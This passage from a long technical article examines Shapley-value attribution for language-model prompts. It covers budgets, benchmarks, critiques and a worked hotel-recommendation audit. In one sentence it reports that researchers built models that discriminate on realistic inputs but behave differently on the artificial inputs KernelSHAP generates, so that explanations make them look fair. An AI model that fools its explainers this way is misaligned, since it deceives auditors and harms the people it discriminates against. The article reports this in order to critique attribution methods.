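| 60 | 0.511 | 0.598 | 0.527 |

With 20 calls, SHAP did worse than both CAMAB and ContextCite, but with 60 it was close to CAMAB. ContextCite hardly improved with the extra calls. The comparison with ContextCite is not entirely fair, because its official code uses a different score from the log-probability used for SHAP and CAMAB. On news summaries, SHAP and CAMAB were almost equal from 40 calls onwards, perhaps because important sentences in news articles tend to be in predictable places.

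Pan and colleagues also compared rankings with human-marked evidence for 200 HotpotQA questions, each with at most 40 sentences of context. With 40 calls, humans had marked the top-ranked sentence as evidence in 78% of cases for CAMAB, 68% for SHAP and 5.5% for random rankings. So about one call per sentence can be enough to find one important sentence, at least when a question depends on only a few.

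This result does not extend to the sizes of the credits. Once CAMAB has strong evidence that a sentence helps, it includes that sentence almost every time, so further calls add little information about how much the sentence helps. The final credits come from a linear fit to the coalitions CAMAB selected, and more calls would not generally make them converge to Shapley values.

### Six sources and an exact answer

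Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025), in *MaxShapley*, compared estimates with exact Shapley values on questions with six source documents each. GPT-4.1 nano answered each question from every subset of its sources and graded its own answers. For about 100 questions from each of three datasets, two people also marked which sources were relevant.

MaxShapley scores subsets of sources without generating an answer from each one. A model splits the original answer into key points and rates how well each source supports each point. A subset's score for a point is the highest rating among its sources. For example, if three sources are rated 0.9, 0.6 and 0 on a point, the first two split 0.6 equally and the first also gets the remaining 0.3, so their exact Shapley values are 0.6, 0.3 and 0. Each source's final credit is the average of its values over the key points.

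On MuSiQUE, a dataset of questions that take several steps to answer, MaxShapley's top sources closely matched the marked ones, with a Jaccard similarity of 0.88. KernelSHAP needed at least 15 times as many tokens for a comparable match. MaxShapley used 5.4% of the tokens of the exact calculation, so KernelSHAP must have used about 80%. KernelSHAP saved little because six sources form only 64 coalitions. This result is therefore almost no evidence of how efficient KernelSHAP is on long prompts.

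The two methods also divide different scores among the sources. KernelSHAP estimates how the sources affect newly generated answers, while MaxShapley measures how well they support the existing answer. MaxShapley can therefore credit a source that the model ignored if it supports the answer. That may suit a search engine paying publishers, but the credit is not evidence that the source influenced the model.

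On HotpotQA and on MS MARCO, a collection of web searches, MaxShapley matched the human labels better than the exact Shapley values did. Agreement with human labels is therefore a poor measure of how accurately a method estimates Shapley values. Patel and colleagues suspect that the grading partly explains MaxShapley's better match. In one case, two answers with the same meaning received scores of 0.3 and 1.0 in all ten repetitions, so averaging repeated gradings could not remove the error.

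### Which lengths and budgets have researchers tested?

The table gives the number of calls per player in the tests with known budgets. Document orders take about one call per document.

| Test | Players | Calls per player |
|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues, film reviews | about 1,000–2,000 words | 1–42 |
| Butler and colleagues, film reviews and DROP | 256–512 words | 16–72 |
| Butler and colleagues, HotpotQA | 64–128 sentences | 12–56 |
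| Enouen and colleagues, search results | documents | 3–100 |
| Pan and colleagues, marked evidence | up to 40 sentences | 1 or more |
| Patel and colleagues | 6 documents | up to about 11 |

The low end of the first row comes from a version of SPEX that uses fewer model calls, 2,688 for 1,000 words. Kang and colleagues report that it was often more faithful than additive methods.

Like the earlier benchmarks, these tests all use at least one call per player, so they don't cover a case such as 500 calls for 1,000 tokens. If the players are 50 sentences instead, 500 calls provide ten per sentence, which is well within the tested range. The tests at that ratio measure how well the attributions identify important sentences and predict scores. Only the six-document test compares estimates with exact Shapley values.

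In each study, the researchers tested their own method against others, and theirs generally did best. They also chose the baselines, the budgets and the test, and the choice of test alone can reverse a result, as the ten-paragraph example shows. The results that went against their own methods are therefore especially informative, such as SPEX doing worse than a lasso and TextGenSHAP falling below the original search results.

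## Would the exact Shapley value tell us what drove the output?

Even if an analyst scored every coalition of a long prompt, leaving no sampling error, the highest Shapley value would not by itself show that a sentence drove the answer. People who say that a sentence drove an answer usually mean that the model would have answered differently if the sentence had been removed or replaced. That is a claim about changes to the prompt as written, whereas a Shapley value averages the sentence's effect over many prompts, almost all of them different from that one.

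### Three measures of the same words

The flight question shows how much the two can differ. For each piece, Mohammadi reports the Shapley value, the left-out effect, and the effect of restoring that piece alone to the row of underscores. The table gives these in log-odds for Muse Glimmer. Positive numbers favour "A", the cheaper and slower flight.

| Piece of the prompt | Shapley value | Restored alone | Left-out effect |
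|---|---|---|---|
| "$200" (flight A) | 0.19 | 0.25 | 1.88 |
| "5 hours" (flight A) | −0.20 | 0.25 | −1.94 |
| "$350" (flight B) | −0.03 | −0.25 | 1.50 |
| "2 hours" (flight B) | −0.37 | 0.06 | −2.31 |
| "B." in the instruction | −1.30 | −4.94 | −2.00 |
| "B:" before flight B | −0.95 | −3.88 | −1.75 |
| "or" in the instruction | −0.72 | −0.12 | −3.06 |
| "A" in the instruction | 0.44 | 0.69 | −1.13 |

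The standard errors of these Shapley values are at most 0.05, so sampling error cannot explain the differences. Removing any one price or travel time moves the score by at least six times that piece's Shapley value. Removing "2 hours" raises the probability of "A" from 0.44 to about 0.89, and the model picks the other flight.

A high price for flight B should favour flight A, and in the complete prompt "$350" does so by 1.50. But the complete prompt has a weight of only 1/49 in the average, so it adds just 0.03. Many of the other cases include few of the surrounding words, and a price means little without them. As a result, the Shapley value of "$350" is −0.03. The Shapley value and left-out effect of the "A" in the instruction also have opposite signs, and both are far from zero.

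In all ten versions of the question where one flight was better on price or time and no worse on the other, Muse Glimmer gave the better flight a probability above 0.9. The two prices and two travel times together still received only 11.2% of the credit, by magnitude, so a small share doesn't mean the model mostly ignored them.

Raising flight A's price from $200 to $350 lowered the score by 3.25, while deleting the price lowered it by 1.88. Someone who asks whether the low price drove the choice probably wants to compare it with the higher price, not with an underscore in its place.

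In an extreme case, deleting the top-ranked piece from the complete prompt doesn't change the output. Suppose that, without a hint, a model needs three facts to answer a question correctly. The prompt contains all three facts and a hint that leads the model to guess the right answer when at most one fact is present. With two facts and the hint, the model reasons from the incomplete facts and answers incorrectly. With all three facts, it answers correctly with or without the hint. The exact Shapley values are 1/2 for the hint and 1/6 for each fact, even though deleting the hint from the complete prompt leaves the answer correct and deleting any fact makes it wrong.

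*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) calls an input relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of inputs that guarantees the prediction. It proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant inputs above relevant ones in functions with any number of yes-or-no inputs. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant input can also have a Shapley value of exactly zero. Both papers prove that such functions exist, but they don't establish how often a language model behaves like one.

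### Effects that cancel

Mohammadi inserted the word "only" before the $200 price. This raised Muse Glimmer's probability of "A" from 0.438 to 0.531, making "A" the more likely answer, so by ordinary standards the word drove the new answer. Mohammadi then added "only" to each of the 1,024 wordings that ten small edits to the question can produce. It raised the probability of "A" in 347 of them, lowered it in 429 and left it unchanged in 248. With the word and the ten edits as players, the exact Shapley value of "only" was 0.03 log-odds. Masked text cannot explain this low value, because every prompt in the game was a complete, readable question.

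A piece can therefore have a value near zero because it never matters or because its effects cancel. Mohammadi's smallest example has two edits. The score is −1 with neither edit, 1 with only one of them, and −1 with both. Each edit adds 2 if it comes first and subtracts 2 if it comes second, so both have a Shapley value of zero. Yet undoing either edit in the final prompt would reverse the answer.

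The spread of a piece's contributions across orders distinguishes the two cases. If the piece never matters, the spread is zero. For "$350", a standard error of 0.02 after 1,000 orders implies a standard deviation of roughly 0.6 log-odds, about 20 times the size of its Shapley value. Anyone who samples orders already has the data to calculate this standard deviation, but a heat map of average credits doesn't show it.

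### Repeated facts and joint phrases

Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, discuss an example with the same structure as the three-player game. A beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has at least one of two mutations, and this beetle has both. The philosopher Peter Lipton argued that people prefer the temperature as the explanation because neither mutation was necessary. Kumar and colleagues object that a Shapley attribution still splits the credit among the temperature and both mutations.

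Leaving out one mutation at a time gives each an effect of zero, which agrees with Lipton. But when a prompt states a fact twice, neither those zeros nor the Shapley values of 1/6 show whether the answer depended on the fact. The analyst has to remove both statements together to find out, and doing so lowers the score from 1 to 0.

Repeating one part of a prompt can also change the credit given to other parts. Kumar and colleagues show that adding an exact copy of one feature can alter another feature's Shapley value, even if the model's predictions stay the same on all realistic data. If the prompt states the fact once, the question and the fact get 1/2 each. Adding a second copy of the fact raises the question's credit to 2/3 and lowers the combined credit of the two copies to 1/3, although the model gives the same answer. The question's larger value in the longer prompt doesn't mean that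 the model relied on it more.

Shapley values can also mislead when words act jointly. In the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress", Kang and colleagues found that masking "never" changed a classifier's prediction from positive to negative. Methods that give each word a single number credited both "never" and "fails" with positive sentiment. To see how "fails" can earn positive credit, suppose the score is 1 with both words, −1 with just one of them and 0 with neither. Each word subtracts 1 if it comes first and adds 2 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 1/2. But either word alone makes the score negative, so it would be wrong to call "fails" a positive word for this model. The positive effect comes from the two words together, which an analyst can see by treating them as one player or by estimating interactions, as SPEX does.

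### What stands in for the missing words

The model's reaction to the reference can dominate a Shapley attribution. Mohammadi gives a two-player example in which one player is a product attribute and the other is the wording around it. When the wording is readable, the score is 1 with the attribute and 0 without it. When the wording is masked, the score is $-C$ either way. The Shapley values are 1/2 for the attribute and $C+1/2$ for the wording, so the attribute's share of the credit is

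$$\frac{1}{2(C+1)}$$

The share is 50% if $C$ is 0 and 5% if $C$ is 9, even though the model responds to readable prompts the same way in both cases.

Slack and colleagues exploited this gap deliberately, according to Kumar and colleagues. They built models that discriminated illegally on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial ones that KernelSHAP generates, so the resulting explanations made the models look fair. Masked prompts are a concern even without such deception, because a language model has probably seen little text like them. *shapr* (2025), a paper on software for Shapley values, makes the same objection for tabular data, that a model's output has little practical relevance at combinations of inputs that never occurred in training.

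Mohammadi's median attribute share on Qwen 3.8 27B was 19.1% with underscores as placeholders and log-odds as the score. It stayed between 16.4% and 24.6% under eight alternatives: six other placeholders (an empty string and five sets of random tokens) and two other scores (the probability of "A" and its logarithm). The low share therefore isn't specific to underscores. But it is a total over four pieces and a median over 16 prompts, so the credit of single words could have moved more. All the replacements also leave broken text, so the test cannot show how readable substitutes would affect the share.

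Replacing a removed word with another that fits the sentence can introduce a new meaning. In *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, Lu (2025) studies a BERT classifier that labels the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. One coalition keeps "is fun but" and fills the other two places with words that fit. The classifier gives "practice is fun but brief" a 51% probability of being negative, but gives "plot is fun but brief" only 3%. Restoring "plot" therefore appears to make the review much less negative, although Lu ranks "plot" second among the words that support the negative label. That ranking is not a firm standard, since Lu chose it by testing rankings that language researchers had proposed. The two probabilities still show how much of a word's credit can come from its replacement.

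Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found a further problem with substitutes that depend on the remaining inputs. Suppose a model computes $y^2$ and ignores a second input, $x$. We want to explain its prediction when both inputs are 5, which is 25. In nearly all other cases, $x$ is 1 and $y$ is 1 or 2 with equal probability, so the average prediction is about 2.5. Knowing that $x$ is 5 is enough to infer that $y$ is 5, so the method divides the difference of about 22.5 equally between $x$ and $y$, even though the model never uses $x$.

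This cannot happen with a fixed reference, such as a row of underscores, and $x$ would get an attribution of zero. Sundararajan and Najmi call this version Baseline Shapley and prove a uniqueness result for it. They add that Shapley's own theorem gives no basis for choosing between the versions, which differ only in the score. Kumar and colleagues call the choice a catch-22 because the analyst must either model how the inputs depend on one another or run the explained model on unnatural inputs.

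Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid placeholders by averaging over every token that could stand in a given position. For prompt $p$, answer $r$ and position $\mu$, the attribution is

$$A_\mu=\log\frac{P(r\mid p)}{\sum_{t}P(r\mid p_{\mu\to t})\,P(t\mid p_{-\mu})}$$

where $p_{\mu\to t}$ is the prompt with token $t$ in that position and $p_{-\mu}$ is the prompt without a token there. The model itself supplies the probability of each substitute. This is a left-out effect, not a Shapley value, and computed literally it needs a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the rest of the prompt makes the original token certain, the attribution is zero even if the model would fail without it.

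The choice of reference can also matter for a whole sentence. Putting "You are a consumer." before the flight question lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability of choosing the cheaper flight from 0.915 to 0.562, yet the sentence received only about 1% of the prompt's credit. The drop is relative to a prompt with no introduction, while the credit is based on the average effect of using the sentence instead of a row of underscores, across masked versions of the question.

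### What the impossibility results prove

Kumar and colleagues give a one-variable example of how a positive credit can mislead. A person's score is $2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in the population. Someone with $x=1$ scores 2, while the average score is 0, so $x$ receives a credit of 2. The score is highest at $x=1$, so raising $x$ would lower it, but the person might take the positive credit to mean the opposite.

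Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, turn this kind of example into a general result. It covers every method that is complete, which is another name for efficiency, and linear, meaning that in a model without interactions each feature's credit depends only on its own part of the model. Shapley values have both properties. The argument goes as follows:

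1. Someone wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves slightly, for example whether it rises or falls.
2. Take any rule for the model's behaviour near the input, and any number as the feature's credit. Some model has both, because its behaviour far away, near the baseline, can be adjusted until the credit comes out right.
3. So a model whose output rises and a model whose output falls can have the same credit, and nobody can tell them apart from that credit.

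Write "specificity" for a test's guaranteed chance of being right about models of one kind, and "sensitivity" for its guaranteed chance of being right about the other. Any test that uses only the credits satisfies

$$\text{specificity}+\text{sensitivity}\le 1$$

and a coin flip achieves the same. The theorem assumes continuous inputs and a class of models rich enough to include certain piecewise linear functions, which ordinary neural networks satisfy.

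The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten small networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They tested whether attributions could show which way to change a feature, or whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular datasets, but no method did well on the image datasets.

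None of these experiments used language models, and the proof doesn't carry over directly to a word that is either present or absent. Bilodeau and colleagues say it would extend to discrete inputs with more than a few values, such as a word that an editor could replace with many others. Even for deletion, a Shapley value does not determine the effect of leaving a player out. With two players, it is the average of the effect of joining first and the effect of joining last. If a player adds 1 when it joins first and 0 when it joins last, its Shapley value is 1/2 and deleting it changes nothing. If it adds 0 first and 1 last, its Shapley value is still 1/2, but deleting it lowers the score by 1.

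Mohammadi gives a similar example for rewording. In the word game, the attribute can receive all the credit however much the score changes when a synonym replaces the surrounding text, because no scored coalition contains the synonym. For questions about a specific change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the changed input. In their setting, this can take about 20,000 evaluations for ten continuous features. Testing one chosen edit to a prompt takes two calls if the score is not random.

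Caraker and colleagues prove a different impossibility, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Their theorem, whose proof they checked in the proof assistant Lean, needs only a set of comparably good models that disagree about which feature matters more. It limits how well one ranking can describe all those models, but not how well a ranking can describe a single, fixed model.

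### The defence from the axioms

Shapley's axioms are most convincing when the aim is to divide something. For example, a platform that pays authors needs shares that add up. Mohammadi makes a similar case for explaining answers. Raising flight A's price lowered Muse Glimmer's score by 3.25 in the original wording and by 2.50 after the ten small edits. Testing the price and the edits separately cannot show how much of their combined effect is due to each, whereas Shapley values divide it by a stated rule.

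Critics usually target additivity. Kumar and colleagues quote a textbook that calls it "mathematically convenient", and they argue that adding two games has little meaning. Adding games does have a clear meaning for log-probabilities, which add up over the tokens of an answer. Their stronger example is a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with a mean of zero. Every input receives the same credit, even if one is 1 and another is 100. Yet increasing the first by 1 would double the output, while increasing the second by 1 would raise it by only 1%.

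Chen and Guo defend Shapley values with further axioms, meant to capture what a financial expert would expect. They prove, among other things, that with a fixed baseline:

- a word that never lowers the score, whatever the other words are, gets a credit of at least zero;
- replacing a word with one that scores at least as high in every context never lowers its credit;
- if swapping one word for its baseline always costs at least as much as swapping another, the first gets at least as much credit.

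Their examples are easy to follow because every coalition is readable. In one, they use the language model BART as a classifier to measure how strongly the sentence "The company is a leading AI lending marketplace" suggests the technology sector. The probability is 0.24 without "AI" and "lending", 0.82 with only "AI", 0.05 with only "lending" and 0.56 with both. The credits are about 0.55 for "AI" and −0.22 for "lending". The left-out effects are 0.51 and −0.26, so the choice of measure hardly matters here.

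The axioms apply when a word's effect has the same direction in every context. "$350" and "only" change direction in the flight question, so the axioms don't determine the sign of their credit. Chen and Guo argue that a method that behaves well in clear cases deserves more trust in complicated ones. This is a reasonable minimum requirement, but left-out effects also satisfy all of the listed axioms, so the axioms are no reason to prefer Shapley values when the two disagree. Chen and Guo also show that credits for different words in different models are not comparable in general, so an analyst could not use them to claim, for example, that one model relies more on a price than another relies on a travel time.

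### Dependence on the prompt and the mechanism inside the model

Shapley values and left-out effects both describe how the score depends on the prompt. If two models give the same score to every coalition, they have the same Shapley values, even if they compute their answers differently.

In the three-player game, a model given both statements of the fact might take the answer from the first, the second or a combination. If it can still answer from either statement when the other is removed, all three mechanisms produce the same table of scores, and each statement gets a Shapley value of 1/6. A user who wants to know which statement the model used would have to examine its internal computations, for instance by changing them during a run.

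Mohammadi states that the method cannot show whether a model's architecture, training data or tokenizer is responsible for a response. Shilpika and colleagues likewise make no claim about the model's decision process. Scores on partial prompts can support the claim that the model would have answered wrongly without either statement, but not that it read the answer from the first one.

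## Which claims can a limited budget support, and how can they be checked?

Suppose a travel assistant has to recommend hotel A or hotel B. Its 2,000-token prompt contains a question, some instructions and 20 retrieved documents of about 95 tokens each. The assistant recommends A, and an analyst suspects that one document, a glowing review, changed the recommendation. The analyst can make 500 model calls. The score is the log-odds of answering "A". Assume that each document's or token's contributions have a standard deviation of 0.5, slightly below the 0.6 for "$350" in the flight question.

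A budget of 500 calls is too small to estimate a Shapley value for every token in a 2,000-token prompt. Evaluating one ordering of the tokens takes 2,001 calls, so 500 calls cover a quarter of it. A standard error of 0.03 for every token would take about 250 orderings, or 500,000 calls. Regression doesn't help, because it has no unique solution when there are fewer calls than tokens.

The same 500 calls can support narrower claims. The table lists five claims, from the least to the most demanding.

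| Claim | What to estimate | Main threat | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the review changes the recommendation | The score with and without it | Random answers, or a model that reacts to any edit | 2 if the score is deterministic |
| The review has a non-zero Shapley value | Its average contribution | Sampling error | 500 for a standard error of 0.03 |
| The review outranks another document | The difference between their Shapley values | Near-ties | About 390 if the values differ by 0.1 |
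| These are the five most important tokens | The order of all 2,000 tokens around fifth place | Near-ties among many tokens | About 390,000 if the gap is 0.1 |
| This token drove the recommendation | The effect of a stated change to it | An average that answers a different question | 2 per change, if the score is deterministic |

### Removing the review

When the score is deterministic, the analyst can test the first claim by scoring the prompt with and without the review. If removing the review lowers the score from 0.8 to −0.5, the recommendation switches to B and the claim is true. This comparison has no sampling error.

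The claim could still be true only because the model reacts to almost any edit, as some models do. Mohammadi inserted four invisible characters after the flight question, which raised Muse Glimmer's probability of "A" from 0.438 to 0.531 and reversed its answer. Adding five blank lines lowered Gemma 4 12B's probability from 0.915 to 0.593. To check for this, the analyst can remove each of the other 19 documents in turn, which takes only 19 more calls. If removing the review changes the score by 1.3 and removing any other document changes it by at most 0.2, general sensitivity to edits is unlikely to explain the review's effect.

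If the assistant samples its answers, one answer each from the original and edited prompts is not enough, because the two could differ by chance. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) draws several answers from each prompt. It measures how similar the original prompt's answers are to one another and to the edited prompt's answers, and compares the two sets of similarities. It then repeatedly shuffles all the answers between the two prompts and counts how often the difference between the sets is at least as large as before. The shuffling takes no further model calls. Five answers from each prompt can be divided in 252 ways, so ten calls can give a p-value as low as 0.004.

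This test works for free text but can miss changes in two-way choices. If the complete prompt produces "A" half the time, two of its answers match half the time, and one of its answers matches an answer from any other prompt just as often. The test would then usually miss even an edit that made the model always answer "A". For the hotels, comparing the shares of "A" directly is better. With 250 answers from each prompt, the standard error of the difference is at most 0.045.

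### Testing one Shapley value with 250 pairs

To test the second claim, the analyst treats the 20 documents as players and keeps the question and instructions in every prompt. The procedure is:

1. Draw a number from 0 to 19, with equal probability.
2. Choose that many of the other documents at random.
3. Score the prompt with these documents, once with the review and once without it.
4. Repeat 250 times and average the differences.

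The standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{250}\approx 0.03$, so a 95% interval extends about 0.06 on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0.15 would be clear evidence of a positive Shapley value. An estimate of 0.02 would not show whether the value is positive or negative, but it would make a value above about 0.08 unlikely.

The same number of calls gives a much more precise estimate here because the analyst measures only one player. If the analyst measured all 20 documents, the same budget would cover 26 orders and give each document a standard error of about 0.10. The prompts are also fairly natural, since a search could well have returned fewer documents.

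Sampling can still miss rare contributions. If each sampled pair had only a 1% chance of showing the review's effect, all 250 pairs would miss it in 8% of runs.

A Shapley value near zero would not show that the review had no effect either, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that made this inference, interpreting values close to zero as showing that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival. In the hotel case, the analyst should report the removal effect next to the Shapley value.

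### Comparing two documents, or all the tokens

The obvious way to compare the review with another document is to estimate both Shapley values separately. For a difference $\Delta$ that the analyst expects to find, Goldwasser and Hooker give the number of contributions needed per player as

$$T=\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha/2}}{\Delta}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2)$$

For a difference of 0.1 and a 5% risk of error, this gives about 193 contributions per document. Each contribution takes two calls, so the comparison takes about 770 calls, which is over budget.

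Measuring the difference directly takes half as many. The Shapley formula implies that

$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{s=0}^{n-2}\ \underset{|S|=s}{\text{average}}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\Big]$$

where $S$ contains neither of the two players. The analyst draws a random set of the other documents, adds the review and scores the prompt, then swaps the review for its rival and scores it again. In the three-player game, swapping the question for one of the statements changes the score by 0 when the other statement is absent and by 1 when it is present. The average of 1/2 equals the difference between 2/3 and 1/6.

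If the two documents' contributions are uncorrelated, 193 swaps, or about 390 calls, are enough for a measured difference of 0.1 to pass the test. Fewer are enough if the contributions tend to rise and fall together. With 390 calls, a true difference of 0.1 would pass only about half the time, and raising that chance to 80% takes twice as many calls.

An analyst who has sampled complete orders can get an interval for the difference between two players' Shapley values without new calls, by subtracting one player's contribution from the other's within each order. Mohammadi did this for the two travel times in the flight question. Their values differed by 0.17 log-odds with a standard error of 0.04, so the ranking of these two players is fairly secure.

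Naming the five most important tokens is much harder. If the fifth and sixth tokens' Shapley values differ by 0.1, telling them apart would take 193 orders, or about 390,000 calls for a 2,000-token prompt. A gap of 0.01 would take a hundred times as many. Certifying the whole set would take even more, because each of the five must be shown to have a higher value than every token outside the set.

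Ranking tokens by the effect of leaving each one out is a different claim, and it takes 2,001 calls. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, reduce this number for models whose internals are accessible. They gradually weaken each token's influence through the attention mask, which controls how much the model draws on each token. They then use the derivatives of the score at the complete prompt to estimate the effect of removing each token. If the higher-order derivatives shrink fast enough, the number of evaluations depends on the accuracy required and not on the length of the prompt, but each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary call. They tested the method on 12 short passages with a one-billion-parameter model, and they acknowledge that removing each passage in turn may be faster at that size.

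### What would it take to say that a token drove the recommendation?

The analyst must define the fifth claim before setting a budget for it. Suppose the review says hotel A is "five minutes" from the station. Deleting "five" leaves a broken phrase, and the analyst probably wants to know whether the assistant would still choose A if the walk took 25 minutes. Testing that replacement takes two model calls if the score is deterministic.

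Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used replacements to test whether a model's answer came from retrieved passages or its memory. They took a number that appeared in both, usually a date, changed it throughout the passages and asked the question again. A model that gave the new number had used the passages, while one that repeated the old number had relied on memory. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers they could classify came from memory.

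Removal tests were poor at distinguishing answers from memory from answers based on the passages. Abbas and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random answer from memory above a random answer from the passages, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Leaving out one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across six models. ContextCite, with 64 random removals per answer, scored 0.51 on Qwen2.5 7B. Abbas and colleagues explain that removing a passage removes support for every possible answer at once, and that the same fact may also be in another passage or in the model's memory. A replacement makes the passages and the model's memory disagree.

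The apparent share of answers from memory depends on how the analyst replaces facts. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the passages but not their titles, which roughly doubled this share. Qwen2.5 7B also kept to the original more often when the change was less plausible: 4.6% of the time when they moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3% when they moved them by more than a century. The analyst should therefore replace the walking time with a believable one in every document that mentions it.

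If the recommendation then switches to B, the analyst can say that the recommendation depended on the stated walking time. This claim is narrower than saying the token "drove" the output, but two calls are enough to support it.

### Choosing the document after seeing a map

So far the analyst has named the review in advance. Analysts also commonly compute a map first and then make a claim about the top document. This inflates the document's apparent effect, because a document is more likely to come first when its sampling error is positive. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) includes a model's most predictive features among the cases the curse affects.

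Suppose all 20 documents have a Shapley value of zero and the analyst spends the full budget on a map. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.10. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate is about 0.18 on average, and its ordinary 95% interval lies entirely above zero in 40% of maps.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated the same problem with many candidates. Ordinary 90% intervals for the winner contained its true value less than 1% of the time when no candidate had a real effect, and 89% of the time when one was far ahead. Selection therefore makes these intervals least reliable when the leaders are close, as they often are after few calls.

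One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which widens all 20 intervals enough to allow for the choice. Each interval would then extend about 0.30 to either side of its estimate. In a simulation by Neufeld and colleagues with one real effect, intervals widened this way contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate had won.

Fresh samples work better here. The analyst can spend 250 calls on a map and the other 250 on 125 new pairs for the document that ranks first. The estimate from the new pairs is not inflated, and its standard error of 0.045 gives a 95% interval of only ±0.09. The estimate must exclude the scores from the map, or part of the inflation returns. *Valuing Winners* (2026) notes that splitting data in this way widens the final interval and does not guarantee that the right candidate wins. Here, halving the calls for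 the map makes it more likely to put the wrong document first.

Direct removal largely avoids the problem when scores are deterministic. If the analyst removes each of the 20 documents in turn and picks the one with the largest effect, that effect is exact for this prompt, though it may be smaller when the question is worded differently.

### Checks in order of cost

An analyst who already has an attribution for the review can check it in several ways. The costs below are for the hotel case.

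1. **Direct removal** takes two calls. If another document repeats the review's content, removing both together takes one more.
2. **A second seed** takes 250 calls for a 250-call map. Disagreement reveals sampling error, but agreement doesn't rule out bias like that of the partition method.
3. **An interval on the difference** between two documents takes about 390 calls if their values are 0.1 apart. Computing a wider interval from orders already sampled is free.
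4. **A shifted grouping** takes about 500 calls at full precision. The review stays a single player while the analyst divides the other documents differently, for instance into sentences. The number of players doesn't affect the cost, because each pair still takes two calls.
5. **Another placeholder** also takes about 500 calls, and fewer earlier scores are reusable. A new grouping keeps the scores of the reference and the complete prompt, but a new placeholder keeps only the latter.

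The last two checks don't need full precision. Fifty pairs give a standard error of 0.07, which is small enough to notice if an effect of 0.3 disappears. Within 500 calls, the analyst could use about 150 pairs for the main estimate and 50 for each check.

The choice among groupings, placeholders and wordings creates another opportunity for selection. Mohammadi recommends writing down the players and the placeholder before the model answers any prompt, so that nobody can keep whichever version gives the hoped-for result. Mohammadi also asks researchers to state the players, reference, scale and uncertainty with every result. Readers need the estimator, calls and seeds as well. For the review, a complete report could be as short as this:

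| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Players | 20 retrieved documents; the review was named in advance |
| Reference | Question and instructions, with "no document" in place of each document |
| Score | Log-odds of "A" against "B", read from the model's probabilities |
| Estimator | Average of 249 paired differences over random coalitions |
| Calls | 498 for the pairs and 2 for direct removal |
| Seeds | One run, seed 41 |
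| Intervals | Shapley value 0.15, 95% interval 0.09 to 0.21; removal effect 1.3, deterministic |

### A cheap map, or direct tests only?

The argument for a map is that analysts must choose what to test before they can run a direct test. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, offer their token-by-token sensitivity maps as a quick way to explore a prompt and find dependencies that other methods may overlook. For this use, a map's credits only need to be accurate enough to suggest what to test next.

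Direct removal can also be used to find documents that may be influential. Removing each of the 20 documents one at a time takes 21 model calls, including one for the complete prompt. Removing every pair as well brings the total to 211, which is enough to find any two documents that repeat the same decisive fact. If the scores are deterministic, these effects are exact.

A Shapley map has an advantage over removing documents one or two at a time when more than two documents overlap. Suppose three documents place hotel A near the station, and any one of them is enough to raise the score by 1. Removing one or two of them doesn't change the score, so the effect doesn't show up in any of the 211 calls. Removing every set of three would take another 1,140 calls. In a Shapley map, each of the three documents has a value of 1/3, and with 26 orders the standard error is about 0.09, so all three should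 stand out. One more call, with all three removed, would then confirm that the recommendation depends on the fact they share.

An analyst who reads the 20 documents might notice the repetition without a map, but reading is less practical with hundreds of documents. For the hotel prompt, starting with the 21 single removals makes sense because they use little of the budget. If they don't explain the recommendation, a map of the documents is a reasonable next step, as long as enough calls remain to test any explanation drawn from it.
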